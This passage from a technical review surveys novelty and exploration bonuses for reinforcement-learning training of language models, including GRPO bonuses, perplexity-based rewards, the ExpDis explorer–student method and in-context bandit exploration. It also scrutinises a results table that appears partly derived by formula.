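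The improvement was much larger for proteins. Finding a plausible sequence took 240.3 attempts on average with random selection and 6.7 with selection by novelty. (Plausibility was assessed with a structure-prediction program, not in a laboratory.) As in Foster and colleagues' theory, the method reduced the number of checks but not the amount of computation, since the model still had to generate the whole pool.

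For training, Tuyls and colleagues add the bonus to GRPO's reward. If seven of eight solutions have identical feature vectors and the eighth's vector points in an unrelated direction, the bonus is about 1/7 for each of the seven and 1 for the eighth. The calculation starts over with each batch, so a solution the model has written many times before still gets the full bonus if nothing else in the batch resembles it. The bonus therefore works like an episodic bonus rather than a lifelong count.

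With 80 samples per problem, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved as many problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, as the GRPO model did with 256. When k, the number of samples per problem, was large, GRPO alone scored below the base model, while training with the bonus preserved or improved the base model's score. A simpler method that rewards correct but unlikely solutions did slightly better than the bonus on AIME up to k = 64 and worse beyond that. Training with the bonus also produced solutions that were less likely under the base model, whereas GRPO moved towards solutions that the base model already favoured. This is the best evidence among these studies that a bonus in the reward can counteract the loss of diversity, though it comes from one model and three benchmarks.

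### Surprise as a bonus

*CDE* (2025) bases its bonus on the perplexity of a response, which can be computed without an extra network. Perplexity is high when the model gave its own tokens low probability. Nonsense has high perplexity too, so the method limits the bonus to a fraction of the original reward. Among correct solutions, the more surprising ones then receive the larger relative increase in probability. Perplexity measures how unlikely a response is now, but unlike a count, it doesn't measure how often the model has tried something similar.

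*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies ICM to language models that learn from human preferences. It aims to make their text more varied, not to help them discover correct answers.

A model's output can also stay varied without a novelty bonus. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write stories by having a frozen copy of it compare pairs of drafts. Every 100 steps, they added a new criterion to the comparison. With fixed criteria, improvement levelled off within a few hundred steps, while adding criteria kept the output varied and the model improving past 1,000 steps. The changing reward stopped the model from exploiting one fixed target, although such changes are a problem for an agent trying to learn stable values.

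### Keeping the explorer separate

A model trained for novelty may get worse at things the reward does not measure. A mathematics reward would not detect that the model had forgotten most of its general knowledge. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, therefore use two copies of the model. Their method, ExpDis, works as follows:

1. An explorer trains for 200 steps with a reward for correctness plus an RND bonus computed from its hidden states. Only correct solutions earn the bonus, because otherwise the explorer learns to write novel nonsense.
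2. A filter removes solutions that are wrong, too long or repetitive, and keeps the shortest remaining solution to each question, up to 500 in total.
3. A second copy, the student, learns to imitate these solutions and then trains for 100 steps on correctness alone.

The whole process can repeat, with each student as the starting point for the next round. Like Go-Explore, it separates finding solutions from learning a reliable policy. The comparison method is DAPO, an improved form of GRPO, with the same total of 300 steps. These are the reported averages over five mathematics benchmarks for the smallest of three models:

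| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.42% | 73.82% |
| DAPO | 45.63% | 74.64% |
| DAPO with the bonus in its reward | 45.08% | 74.43% |
| DAPO, four times as many steps | 47.28% | 76.24% |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.93% | 77.83% |
| ExpDis, several rounds | 51.81% | 83.04% |

At face value, the table shows that the bonus hurts when added to the model's own reward but helps when given to a separate explorer, and that longer training does not close the gap.

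However, two of the rows can be calculated from the others. The scores for four times as many steps are halfway between those for DAPO and one round of ExpDis (the average of 45.63 and 48.93 is 47.28). The scores for DAPO with the bonus are a quarter of the way from DAPO to the base model (0.75 × 45.63 + 0.25 × 43.42 = 45.08). These two formulas reproduce the published scores for all three models at all seven values of k, to within about 0.01 points. Separate training runs would not produce this pattern by chance. Unless Punjwani and Goldblum can explain it, these rows are not evidence about either comparison, and the rest of the table should be treated with caution too.

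The table can't be used to determine how much the novelty bonus contributes, even if every number in it were correct. ExpDis also filters solutions, trains a fresh copy of the model on them and restarts several times, and any of these steps could help without a bonus. Training an explorer on correctness alone, then applying the same filtering and imitation, would separate the effect of the bonus from that of the other steps. Replacing RND with an elliptical bonus or a nearest-neighbour distance lowered the one-round score by at most 1.6 points, so the choice of bonus seems to matter less than the rest of the procedure.

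### Exploring without changing the weights

A language model can also act as an agent whose only memory is the text in its prompt. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested how well such agents explore in simple bandit problems. They described the arms in words, listed the results so far and asked the model to choose. Only one of the many combinations of model and prompt explored satisfactorily: GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning and a summary of each arm's results that a separate program had computed. In a typical failure, the model permanently abandoned the best arm after a few early pulls, as a greedy agent does. The models date from mid-2023 or earlier, so the result is little evidence about current ones, but it shows that a model can know about exploration from text and still explore poorly.

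In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025), Arumugam and Griffiths had a language model carry out the steps of PSRL instead of relying on it to explore by itself. One call to the model draws a plausible hypothesis about the environment from a written description of the agent's beliefs, another picks the best action under that hypothesis, and a third revises the description after the episode. They report that this agent explored considerably better than other language-model agents in text-based tasks that require careful exploration. PSRL's regret bound does not apply to this agent, because the bound assumes sampling from the exact posterior, and a language model's revisions are not guaranteed to follow Bayes' rule.
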